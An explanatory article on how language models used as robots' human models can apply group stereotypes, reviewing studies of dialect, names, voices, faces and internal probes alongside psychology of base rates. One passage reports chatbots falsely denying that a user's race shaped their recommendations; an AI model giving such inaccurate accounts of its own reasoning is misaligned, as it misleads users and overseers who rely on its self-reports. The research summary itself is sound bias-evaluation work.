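# Stereotyped priors when robots use language models to predict human behaviour

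## How robots and assistants use language models to predict people

Before a robot hands someone a cup or starts vacuuming around them, it needs to estimate what they will do next, what they want, or how they will react. The part of the robot that makes this estimate is called its human model. Engineers used to write human models by hand or fit them to recordings of people. In the 2020s, some began to use large language models instead. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, so it can continue a description of someone in a kitchen with a plausible account of what they do next.

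That body of text is also full of generalisations about old people, men, nurses and foreigners. When a robot has little information about the person in front of it, its predictions may be based on these generalisations. Psychologists have long studied the same tendency in people.

### A household example

In a hypothetical case, a robot arrives in the home of Ruth, who is 81. On the first evening she starts up the stairs with a laundry basket, and the robot has to estimate whether she would like it to carry the basket.

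The robot's prior is the probability it assigns to "she wants help" before it counts any evidence about Ruth. Suppose the prior is 0.7. That number may come from a stereotype, which is a belief about a group that a person or machine applies to one of its members. Here, the stereotype would be that older people are frail and welcome help. A stereotype can be false, exaggerated or roughly accurate. Checking it requires the base rate, which is how often the trait or behaviour occurs in the group. If 40 in 100 people of Ruth's age would accept the offer, the base rate is 0.4, and the robot's prior was exaggerated.

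Then Ruth waves the robot away. This is individual evidence: information about her own words, acts or circumstances. (Psychologists call it individuating information.) Suppose that people who want help wave a robot away one time in ten, and people who don't want help do so six times in ten. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(wants help | waves it away) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28.

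If the robot had started from the base rate, its estimate would have been 0.10. If a second refusal counts as much as the first, the two estimates drop to about 0.06 and 0.02, and the bad prior hardly matters. An exaggerated prior therefore distorts predictions most early on, and it continues to distort them if the robot keeps no record of refusals or gives them too little weight.

### Why a robot needs a human model at all

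A robot that only followed orders could mostly avoid predicting people, but giving orders takes work. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) argue that instructing a household robot action by action does not scale, and they formally define what a robot has to predict to help without being asked.

In their account a person pursues goals, such as setting the table or watering the plants. What a goal is worth depends on the state of the house and on a hidden state, such as hunger or tiredness, which the robot cannot observe. Every action costs the person some effort. The robot is useful to the extent that

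ΔV − ΔC

is positive, where ΔV is the change in the value of the goals achieved and ΔC is the change in effort, both measured against what would have happened with no robot in the house. A cereal bowl in the right place saves the person a trip. A bowl in the wrong place means that someone has to find it and move it back, and the effort goes up. The robot cannot estimate either quantity without predicting what the person was going to do.

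How much a robot has to predict depends on what the person has told it. On a rigid assembly line, it may know both the goal and the worker's exact sequence of movements, so it has nothing to predict. If it knows the goal but not how the person works, it has to infer their habits. The hardest case is what Patel and Chernova call unprompted assistance, where the robot has only the current state of the house and whatever it has seen before. In a new home, as on Ruth's first evening, it has seen almost nothing.

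### The older kinds of human model

*Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023) divides earlier models of people into two families. Theory-of-mind models start from assumptions about how minds work. In the Bayesian version, the designer assumes that people act rationally on their beliefs and revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the robot can infer what someone believes or wants from what they do. Theory-of-mind models need little data, but people often don't behave as assumed. Black-box models make few assumptions and learn patterns from recorded behaviour, which takes large amounts of interaction data that is slow and expensive to collect. There are also hybrids, such as MIRROR, which starts with the robot's model of itself and adjusts it to a particular person using a small amount of that person's data. Zhang and Soh doubt that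 any of these methods captures mental states such as emotions well.

Conversational robots had a cruder arrangement. Atuhurra (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed more than 250 papers and describes the usual chain of parts: a speech recogniser, a classifier that matches each utterance to one of a set of user intents, a dialogue manager and a speech synthesiser. The humanoid robot Sophia uses a rule-based controller and neural networks to manage dialogue.

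These designs are limited, but their assumptions about people can be traced to a rule somebody wrote or a dataset somebody collected. In a Bayesian model, the prior is a number that an engineer can look up and change. A language model has no single rule or number to look up, because whatever it has learned about 81-year-olds is spread over billions of numerical weights.

### How to read a prediction off a language model

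Zhang and Soh's method needs no training on the task, which is what "zero-shot" means in their title. It first uses a template to turn the current scene and the history of the interaction into a text prompt, x. One example prompt describes a living room with six people, four of them standing in a group with a radius of 0.92 metres, and a robot about to vacuum in the direction it is facing.

Next, the researcher decides what to predict, z, and lists its possible values. Here z is how socially appropriate the vacuuming would be, with five answers from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". Each answer gets a label one token long, such as a letter or a digit. (A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or a piece of one.) The labels are used because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which tends to be lower for longer answers,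 so comparing the full answers would favour the shorter ones.

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program looks up the probabilities of the listed labels and uses them as the prediction, p(z|x), the probability of z given the text x. The models produced something off the list in fewer than 3% of cases, which Zhang and Soh counted as errors. A planner, the part of a robot that chooses actions by comparing their predicted results, can then use the probabilities like those from any other human model. Zhang and Soh tried this with a robot arm that passes kitchen utensils.

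The distribution p(z|x) is meant to approximate how real people would respond in the real situation. It can be wrong because the text leaves something out or because the model's probabilities differ from people's. The method also returns a single set of probabilities that doesn't separate the prior from the evidence. If the template mentions that the person is 81, the answer depends on that too, but the output doesn't show how much.

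### The first tests

Zhang and Soh tested the method on three datasets with two language models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's smaller FLAN-T5-XXL. The task in MANNERS-DB is to judge how appropriate a robot's action is in a simulated household scene, and 15 people had rated each scene. Trust-Transfer has 189 cases in which a participant rated their trust in a robot, watched it attempt two tasks, and rated it again; the model predicts the second rating. SocialIQA is a general multiple-choice test of social common sense, with three answers per question. For each dataset, they compared the language models with a previously published specialised model.

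| Dataset | Error measure (lower is better) | text-davinci-003 | FLAN-T5-XXL | Purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | root mean square error | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | mean absolute error | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| SocialIQA | share of wrong answers | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

This is a good result for models with no training on the tasks. On trust, text-davinci-003 equalled a specialised model, 0.158 against 0.159.

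The result is less reassuring about stereotypes. Onlookers, rather than the people in the scene, supplied the labels in MANNERS-DB and SocialIQA, so a language model that shared the onlookers' assumptions would score well whether or not those assumptions were true. The errors are also averaged over everyone, so a model could reach 0.158 overall and still do noticeably worse on older participants than on younger ones. Zhang and Soh acknowledge that the models may have been trained on some of the material, since the raw datasets were public.

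Because MANNERS-DB has many ratings per scene, the researchers could also check whether the models reproduced the amount of disagreement among people. They compared entropy, which measures how widely probabilities are spread. The entropy of text-davinci-003's predictions was 0.645 times the human value, and that of FLAN-T5-XXL's was 1.281 times the human value. A robot relying on text-davinci-003, the larger model, would have treated contested questions of manners as more settled than they were.

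Some failures were errors in spatial reasoning. Text-davinci-003 matched the human majority 96% of the time for carrying small objects, but only 52% of the time for mopping the floor. Zhang and Soh selected 56 scenes where the model had labelled the robot's action acceptable even though it would clearly have invaded someone's personal space. They then asked both models directly whether the robot would intrude, and both got all 56 wrong. Text-davinci-003 got 15 right when it had to reason step by step. One of its answers was that a cleaning area of 2 metres would not disturb a person standing 0.53 metres away.

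The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. FLAN-T5-XXL did badly on Trust-Transfer mostly because it copied the participant's first rating. Zhang and Soh suspected that the prompt's layout looked like a set of worked examples to imitate. When they rewrote the prompt without changing the facts, the error fell from 0.211 to 0.165. This makes it harder to test whether a group label changes a prediction, because rewording alone can also change it.

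Both models are long obsolete, so the mopping scores are not a good guide to what language models can do in late 2026. Reading people in live interaction still seems to be hard, at least for one recent robotics model. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) specialised for robots. The test used conversations from month-long deployments of social robots in people's homes. The model had to say from the transcript alone whether the robot had made a social error, shown social competence, or done neither. It was right 29.6% of the time, against 26% for GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. It scored 38.2% at naming finer social attributes, such as the person's engagement, against 41% for GPT-4o-mini, a gap within the older model's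 margin of error. Adding a still image lowered Gemini's score on these attributes to 34.2%.

### Trust runs in two directions

In the Trust-Transfer test, "trust" means the person's trust in the robot. Atuhurra's review also uses the word this way. Users form trust from a robot's appearance and their past experience, withdraw it after an error, and may restore it after an apology. Most robotics papers with "trust" in the title are about people's trust in robots.

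Besides predicting how much a person trusts a robot, a language model can estimate how reliable the person is, for example whether a visitor at the door is really the neighbour's son, or whether a patient took his pills as he says he did. The model's trust in a person is how far its output treats that person as reliable. Stereotypes about honesty and competence would do harm by distorting this estimate, because the robot could treat an honest person as a liar, whereas an error in predicting the person's trust misjudges the robot's own reputation. Low error on Trust-Transfer is no evidence that a model judges people's reliability accurately.

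### What is in use in 2026

The best-documented product is ElliQ, a tabletop companion made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics for older people who live alone. It looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen, so it is closer to a talking assistant with a body than to a household robot. Thousands of American homes have one, according to the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026), and the centre is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with it for about eight weeks. In 2026, Washington State began to reimburse it through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, according to the preprint *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026). Two of the preprint's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, one as its chief executive.

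ElliQ runs on language models and starts conversations itself, so it has to estimate whether its owner is free and in the mood to talk. Skuler, the chief executive, told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that a "relationship orchestrator" combines several language models and mimics theory of mind. According to the abstract of a May 2026 talk at the Embedded Vision Summit, ElliQ senses whether someone is present, interprets whether they are available and looks for behavioural cues that it is the right moment to step in. It does not always find the right moment. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old owner interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Forget Gen Z*, likes that ElliQ remembers details about him but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

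Berlinger and colleagues describe how ElliQ modifies its suggestions as it learns what a user wants, and how a goal proposed by a caregiver needs the user's consent. Their focus is ethics, and they do not explain how ElliQ makes its predictions, so it is unclear how it predicts what a user wants in the first days, before it has anything to learn from. The designers do know in advance that nearly every customer is old and lives alone.

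Robots that predict what people want and fetch it are mostly still in laboratories. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) called home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "mostly a pipe dream", though it said some developers were getting closer. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' prototype *HomeBody* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Astra directs a humanoid robot around an unfamiliar kitchen. When someone mentions having forgotten their medicine, the robot finds it using images stored earlier.

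Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *HEIR* how much such a system gains from information about the actual person. They recorded 17 people wearing eye-tracking glasses while making requests of a remotely operated robot, then had a vision-language model work out what each person meant. Given only the words, the model located the right objects 20% of the time. With the robot's cameras, the person's own view and their gaze direction, it located them 78% of the time.

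More history doesn't guarantee better help. In a simulation, Patel and Chernova gave GPT-4o-mini up to 14 days of a household's activity and had it predict where the person would want things next. When the simulated person reacted to the robot, the predictions created about 1.7 extra actions for every action the person would have taken alone. A second language model played that person, so the simulation may partly explain the size of the increase. When the simulated person followed a script instead, the same predictor saved about 20% of the work. Patel and Chernova's own system, which sorts past actions into goals before forecasting, saved work with both simulated people.

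Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026), in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, rely less on the language model. Their program, GLOBE, counts how often activities and objects have followed one another in a particular household and predicts the next object from those counts. It uses GPT-4.1 only when its confidence falls below 0.5. On simulated routines, GLOBE scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The counts alone scored 0.72, and the language model alone, with no record of the household, scored 0.29. The researchers also ran GLOBE on a real mobile robot in a single scene as a proof of concept.

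In one of GLOBE's sample prompts, the activity is breakfast, the person has moved a spoon, a bowl and the milk, and the language model has to pick the next object from a cup, a plate, a cereal box and a knife. It picks the cup, though the cereal box looks at least as likely. The only information specific to this household is the objects just moved and the list of candidates, and the prompt contains nothing about who is eating. The answer therefore depends largely on what people in general reach for at breakfast, and GLOBE uses the language model in exactly the cases where it has little data from the household itself.

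## How a person's group becomes known to the model

A stereotype about a group can affect a prediction only if something in the input reveals the group. Nothing in GLOBE's breakfast prompt revealed one. The cue may be an identity label, which names the group, such as "an older adult", or something less direct, like a dialect or a favourite dish. When a model adjusts its answers to a group it has inferred from indirect cues, researchers call this implicit personalisation.

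Researchers can find out whether a cue matters with a counterfactual test, in which they change only that cue and check whether the prediction changes. Ruth's robot could receive two descriptions of the same woman on the same stairs with the same laundry basket, one giving her age as 81 and the other as 31. If the predicted probability that she wants help differs, the model has used her age. That alone doesn't make the prediction wrong, since 81-year-olds may accept help more often.

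A prediction that runs through a group can go wrong in two ways, which a simplified formula separates:

P(wants help | cue) = Σ P(group | cue) × P(wants help | group),

where the sum runs over the possible groups. Suppose that the base rate is still 0.4 for people over 80 and is 0.1 for younger people. Ruth's daughter, who is 55, comes to visit, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to her being over 80. Its prediction is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37, when the figure for her real age group is 0.1. The robot has guessed the group wrongly. With Ruth herself it may be certain of her age and still predict 0.7 instead of 0.4, because it makes too much of a correct guess. Better perception would help the daughter and do nothing for Ruth.

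Most of the evidence on these errors comes from chatbots and from models that received recordings or photographs, rather than from robots at work.

### Stored profiles and memory

The most deliberate way to tell a model about someone is to write a description in advance, which developers can put in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, did this in two ways in a Google DeepMind experiment where 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships over five days. For some participants, the chatbot received a summary of a long survey about their background, personality and hobbies. For others, it received a summary of their earlier sessions, which a language model rewrote each night. For a third group, the chatbot kept no information.

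The designers intended all of this, but another model wrote the summaries. For example, it turned a score of 4 out of 5 on a personality scale into "often stays on task". The experiment compared having a profile with having none, so it measured the effect of personalisation as a whole. Isolating the effect of age would require giving the model two profiles that differ only in age.

A profile can also imply a group without naming it. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT political opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination without naming a party. In one version, they typed the opinions into the settings, where users can describe themselves. In the other, they relied on ChatGPT's memory, which automatically saves notes from conversations by a method OpenAI has not published. ChatGPT saved nothing when they stated the opinions,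 even up to ten times. After eight messages arguing for abortion rights, it saved a note beginning "Strongly supports abortion rights", and it then saved support for diversity programmes after a single sentence.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new session. The answers for the Republican-leaning opinions used "economy" and "local" more often, and the answers for the Democratic-leaning opinions used "democracy" and "global" more often. Settings and memory had similar effects. The experiment used only three accounts and eight questions, and ChatGPT's answers vary between runs anyway, so it is better evidence of how a group gets into the stored text than of how much the answers change.

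### What people say

People also state their group themselves, or a relative states it for them. A designer who lets a robot listen intends it to hear such remarks, but hasn't decided how it should use them.

*Stereotype or Personalization* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared stating a user's race with giving weaker cues to it. The researchers generated about 120,000 requests for advice on universities, or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and sent them to seven chatbots. Some requests included a sentence such as "keep in mind, I am Black". Others mentioned something that people associate with a racial group, such as a sport or an organisation, or used features of a dialect. A baseline version had no racial cue. The researchers used government statistics to calculate what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's racial group.

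Stating a race changed the recommendations most. Mentioning activities or organisations associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or no effect. White users got much the same places whether or not they stated their race, because requests that didn't mention race already produced recommendations that suited them. A counterfactual test that adds only "I am White" would therefore find almost no change and could wrongly suggest that the model ignores race.

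When a user has stated their race, the model doesn't have to guess it, so any remaining error comes from how it uses the information. Llama 3.1 70B recommended so few neighbourhoods to Black users that they contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. The neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half. Someone who mentions being Black may well want the model to take that into account, but they probably don't want it to leave out most of the city.

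Kantharuban and colleagues also had the user ask whether race had influenced the answer. When race was only implied, the chatbots acknowledged an influence in at most 7.7% of cases. Some of the denials were false. When Gemini 1.5 Pro denied using race, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 17.8% Black on average, against 11.3% for users who had revealed nothing. Other denials were about right. The universities GPT-4o mini recommended to Black users were 11.18% Black on average, against 11.17% for users who had revealed nothing. Asking a model whether race influenced its answer is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

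### Names and dialect

The input includes a person's name whenever they introduce themselves or their account stores it, usually so that the system can address them. The name also carries associations with a culture or a gender, even though nobody asked for them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite research in which models tied names to particular cultures, most strongly to those of Korea, India and Russia. The counterfactual test is easy to run on names, because a researcher can swap the name and leave every other word unchanged.

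Dialect is harder to isolate, because people who speak differently often talk about different things too. Sociolinguists address this with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it to text in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

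The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. They also ran the test on tweets that didn't match in meaning, a less controlled but more realistic comparison, and combined the results.

Across 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives that the models associated with African American English most closely matched the stereotypes that Americans had reported in 1933. When the researchers explicitly asked about African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive. Training on human feedback had improved those models' associations with the named group but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's text was the only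 evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

The models Hofmann tested are now old, and later studies have extended the design. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on 35 matched pairs of short texts and collected 144,402 answers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the two versions of a tweet separately and side by side, and showed more bias side by side. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) added Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, using 260 sentences in four versions and three housing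 scenarios. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, so the test may partly measure how a model responds to a model's imitation of Nigerian speech.

Models differ in whether they adapt to a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on text in African American English, and all six gave a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to one in the dialect. When the models had to choose between two continuations, Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%, and Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63.4% of the time. A robot that used Phi-4 to predict what a speaker of the dialect will say next would often predict the wrong words, even if it applied no stereotype to the speaker.

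Dialect markedly affected the models' verdicts in Hofmann's study but hardly changed their recommendations in Kantharuban's. The difference in tasks probably explains part of this. Hofmann's prompts asked what sort of person was speaking and gave the model no other information about them, whereas Kantharuban's users also specified things like test scores and budgets. Another possible reason is that Kantharuban and colleagues changed mostly grammar, and they note that other dialect features might have had more effect. A robot's task is closer to Hofmann's if it must judge whether a speaker is honest, and closer to Kantharuban's if it must fetch a particular cup.

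### Topics of conversation, and how to read the model's guess

The topics a person raises can also suggest their group. A user who asks what to eat besides miso soup has given evidence about their own taste in food, which the designer wants the model to use. The model may also infer that the user is Asian. Its answer may not show whether it has made this inference, so researchers examine the model's internals.

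While a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, read guesses about the user from these numbers with linear probes. A linear probe is a small separate classifier that computes

p = σ(θ · x),

where x is the list of activations (5,120 numbers in the Llama 2 model they studied), θ is a list of weights, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

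To find the weights, the researchers had language models play users of a known age, gender, education or social class in thousands of conversations. They appended an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probe on the activations at its last token. On role-played conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

Real people were harder to classify. In a trial with 19 participants, mostly students and researchers, the readings were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man found that the chatbot had classified him as a woman and kept suggesting dresses.

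Chen, Wu and colleagues could also set the guess manually by adding a list of numbers to the activations. When one participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and set the user's class to "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. In another test, the same setting made it say there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had earlier suggested some. That answer would be wrong even for a user who really was poor, because income doesn't affect which flights exist.

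In the role-played training conversations, a model told to play a woman may talk about stereotypically female things, and the probe then learns the stereotype. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided this problem by training probes on plain introductions, such as a user giving their age. They then used templates to build 14,000 conversations in which a user asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, like bread, and others were stereotypical of one of the groups they studied.

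After stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the user asked, "What is my race?", none of the three models named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers. Less direct questions sometimes revealed the guess. When asked for a story about the user at a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

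When users stated their group, this helped the models identify it, but not always. Gemma still represented White users who talked about things stereotypical of another race as members of that group more often than as White. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when the topics conflicted with the gender the user had stated. Only Gemma's answers consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often. The other two models also misidentified some users internally, but this had no consistent effect on their answers.

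A probe can thus detect a group that makes no difference to the answer. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured both sides of this. They wrote pairs of dialogues that differed only in cues to the user's race, gender or age, ended each with a request for five films, and ran 50 pairs for each of nine groups on five models. For each pair they calculated

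s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖,

where A is the list of activations at the end of the request and the bars denote the length of the list as a vector. A larger s means that the cues changed the model's internal state more.

The cues changed the film recommendations significantly for four to seven of the nine groups, depending on the model. Cues to being Black or a child did so in all five models, and cues to being White did so in none. Where the recommendations changed a lot, s usually tracked the change from one dialogue to the next, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Where they did not change, the correlation was weak. Two kinds of cue together had 28% to 38% less effect than the sum of each alone, so a robot that picks up both age and gender will not necessarily stereotype twice as much. Yan and colleagues also suppressed some effects by removing the corresponding activations.

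### The voice

In the older systems that Atuhurra describes, a speech recogniser passes only the words to the language model. Newer speech models process the sound itself, so they also receive cues to the speaker's age and gender. Developers of these models often want them to use the sound because tone of voice carries meaning, but a robot's maker may have wanted only more accurate speech recognition.

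*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models. Each model received the same request in four forms, as speech and as a transcript, each with and without a written statement of the speaker's group. Comparing speech with the transcript isolates the effect of the voice. Comparing speech with and without the written statement shows whether a model that seems fair has only failed to detect the speaker's group from the voice. The voices were synthetic, which makes the comparison better controlled but may leave out cues that real voices carry.

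In the stereotype test, a model had to choose between a stereotypical continuation and one that went against the stereotype, so 50% is balanced. For elderly speakers, four of the models gave these results:

| Model | Elderly speakers correctly identified | Stereotypical choices, voice only | Stereotypical choices, age stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
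| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

Across all eight models, replacing the transcript with an elderly voice raised stereotypical choices by only 4 percentage points on average, while adding the speaker's age in writing raised them by a further 20.1. Voxtral looks fair when given only the voice, but it mostly failed to recognise elderly speakers, and it stereotyped heavily once it was given their age in writing. It could therefore stereotype more if it became better at recognising age from speech. Qwen3-Omni could identify elderly speakers when asked, but it made little use of their age until it was given in writing.

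Ambilduke and colleagues also tested the opposite failure, in which a user asks for an adapted answer and doesn't get it. The models received descriptions of a child's and an adult's style of answer and had to use the one that fitted the speaker. Compared with the transcript, speech raised accuracy by 61.1 points for child speakers and lowered it by 47.2 points for adults, because the models shifted towards the child profile whoever was talking. Wrong guesses about age don't fully explain the shift, since Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni identified most adults correctly and still showed it. The researchers suspect that training on speech favours a chatty style, which resembles the child profile, but an adult would still find such answers condescending.

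For gender, the models had to pick the health advice or product meant for the speaker's sex. When asked directly, they correctly identified the gender of 95.2% of female and 83.2% of male speakers on average, but on the health questions they chose correctly for 82.6% of women and only 31.9% of men. Their bias towards the female answer was almost as strong when they had only a transcript. Accuracy rose sharply for both groups when the gender was stated in writing.

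### The camera image

The camera a robot uses to find cups and avoid people's feet also captures the person's face, clothes and living room. Comparing photographs of different people doesn't isolate the effect of the face, because everything else in the picture differs too. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore changed only the face. They took eight real photographs for each of six occupations and used an image-editing model to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five racial groups and two genders. The resulting dataset, FOCUS, contains 480 images.

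The edits changed the face area about six times as much as the rest of the image, and GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images it checked. But the edits also changed the facial expression in 12.1% of the images.

The accompanying benchmark, REFLECT, tested five vision-language models on three tasks. In the first, a model saw two versions of one photograph and chose who earned more, who was better educated, or whom it would be more comfortable asking for directions. The models tended to favour male faces on income and female faces on approachability, a judgement close to trust, so they did not prefer one gender overall. On income, they often ranked Black women below every other group. However, the prompt told the models to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", including stereotypes, so a model that has learned a stereotype but would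 never otherwise apply it would give the same result.

In the second task, the models predicted one person's salary bracket or education from the photograph alone. They put men in higher salary brackets on average. But when the researchers checked how much the results depended on the particular photographs, the average gender gap was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question. DeepSeek-VL2 gave nearly the same answer for everyone, so its results were uninformative.

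In the third task, the model recommended a salary after seeing an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. Every face was paired with the same biographies. Across the six occupations combined, Llama 3.2's recommendations differed significantly by race, while GPT-5's differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.055) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were far from significant (p = 0.47). But Gemini's recommendations for cooks, nurses and teachers did differ significantly by race. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out when occupations are combined, so a robot could pass a test averaged over many situations and still treat people differently in some of them.

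## What psychology found about judging individuals by their group

People also notice a stranger's group before they know much else about them. In *The perceptual determinants of person construal*, Cloutier, Mason and Macrae (2005) showed people ordinary faces and faces that were upside down, blurred or visible only briefly. People could tell which category a face belonged to more easily than whose face it was.

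Psychologists have spent half a century studying what happens when an observer who knows someone's group also learns something about the individual. Most of their participants were students judging people on paper or on film, so the conditions were about as artificial as a text prompt.

### Base rates and descriptions

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Another 86 people read the same story with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was a careful, conservative 45-year-old who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

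Bayes' rule determines how far apart the two groups' answers should have been. Written in odds, it is

O = Q × R,

where Q is the odds that a man is an engineer before anyone reads his description, R is how many times likelier the description is for an engineer than for a lawyer, and O is the odds afterwards. Nobody knows R for Jack, but it is the same for both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. The odds in the group with 70 engineers should be (70/30) / (30/70) = 5.44 times those in the other group. If one group says 50%, the other should say about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

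The participants understood the base rate, since they correctly answered 30% and 70% when they had no description. They also read about Dick, a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and well liked. Nothing in this description bears on whether he is an engineer, so the answers should again have been 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called representativeness. In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather uncreative student who made science-fiction jokes. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. The graduate students also estimated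 that predictions from the kind of personality test behind the sketch would be right only 23% of the time.

A related experiment varied how reliable the descriptions were said to be. People told that predictions based on them were right 27% of the time were less confident than people told 55%, but their rankings were no closer to the base rates. A robot that made the same mistake would report more uncertainty when its microphone was bad but still make the same prediction.

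In later research, the claim that people ignore base rates has held up less well than the finding that they often give them too little weight. In an experiment by Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), participants used the base rates more when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves. People also do better when a problem gives counts, such as "10 out of 100 people", instead of percentages, according to Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy*.

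This result is easy to misapply to stereotypes. Kahneman and Tversky's participants relied on a stereotype of engineers to interpret Jack's hobbies and neglected the number of engineers. In many other judgments, the stereotype serves as a base rate. Someone who believes that men are more assertive than women has an estimate of how common assertiveness is in each group. If that person neglects the estimate after learning something about a particular woman, they stereotype her less.

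### When one act displaces a stereotype

In *Sex stereotypes and social judgment* (1980), Locksley, Borgida, Brekke and Hepburn reported that when participants knew only a person's sex, or also had some irrelevant details, they expected men to be more assertive than women. When participants also read about a single assertive act, such as interrupting a student who was dominating a class discussion, they expected a man and a woman who had done the same thing to be equally assertive.

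Krueger and Rothbart (1988) found limits to this in *Use of categorical and individuating information in making inferences about personality*. They asked participants to predict aggressive behaviour, and varied the strength of both the group information and the individual evidence. Labels with strong associations, such as "construction worker" and "housewife", still affected predictions after participants had read about one act. The labels no longer affected predictions when the evidence showed the person behaving consistently over time.

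That roughly follows Bayes' rule. In the example of Ruth and the laundry basket, the choice of prior still mattered after one refusal but hardly mattered after two. Locksley's participants may therefore have dropped the group information too quickly, because one act was not enough evidence to make the stereotype irrelevant if it was roughly accurate.

Even irrelevant details about a person can make others rely less on that person's group when judging them. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, asked people whether they would vote for a candidate. Their intentions followed their attitude to the candidate's party less closely when they had read personal details about the candidate that were irrelevant to the choice. The effect was larger when the details were of a kind that usually reveals something about a person. This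 may help explain why irrelevant details led people to ignore the base rate in Dick's case but not the sex stereotype in Locksley's experiment.

Information about an individual also affects some judgments more than others. *Making Sense of People* (Thagard and Kunda, 1997) describes an experiment in which a construction worker or an accountant failed to react to an insult. Participants rated the two men as equally unaggressive, but still thought the construction worker was more likely to punch someone or curse in future. A robot's human model mostly predicts actions, so testing only how it rates people's character could miss the stereotypes that affect the robot's behaviour.

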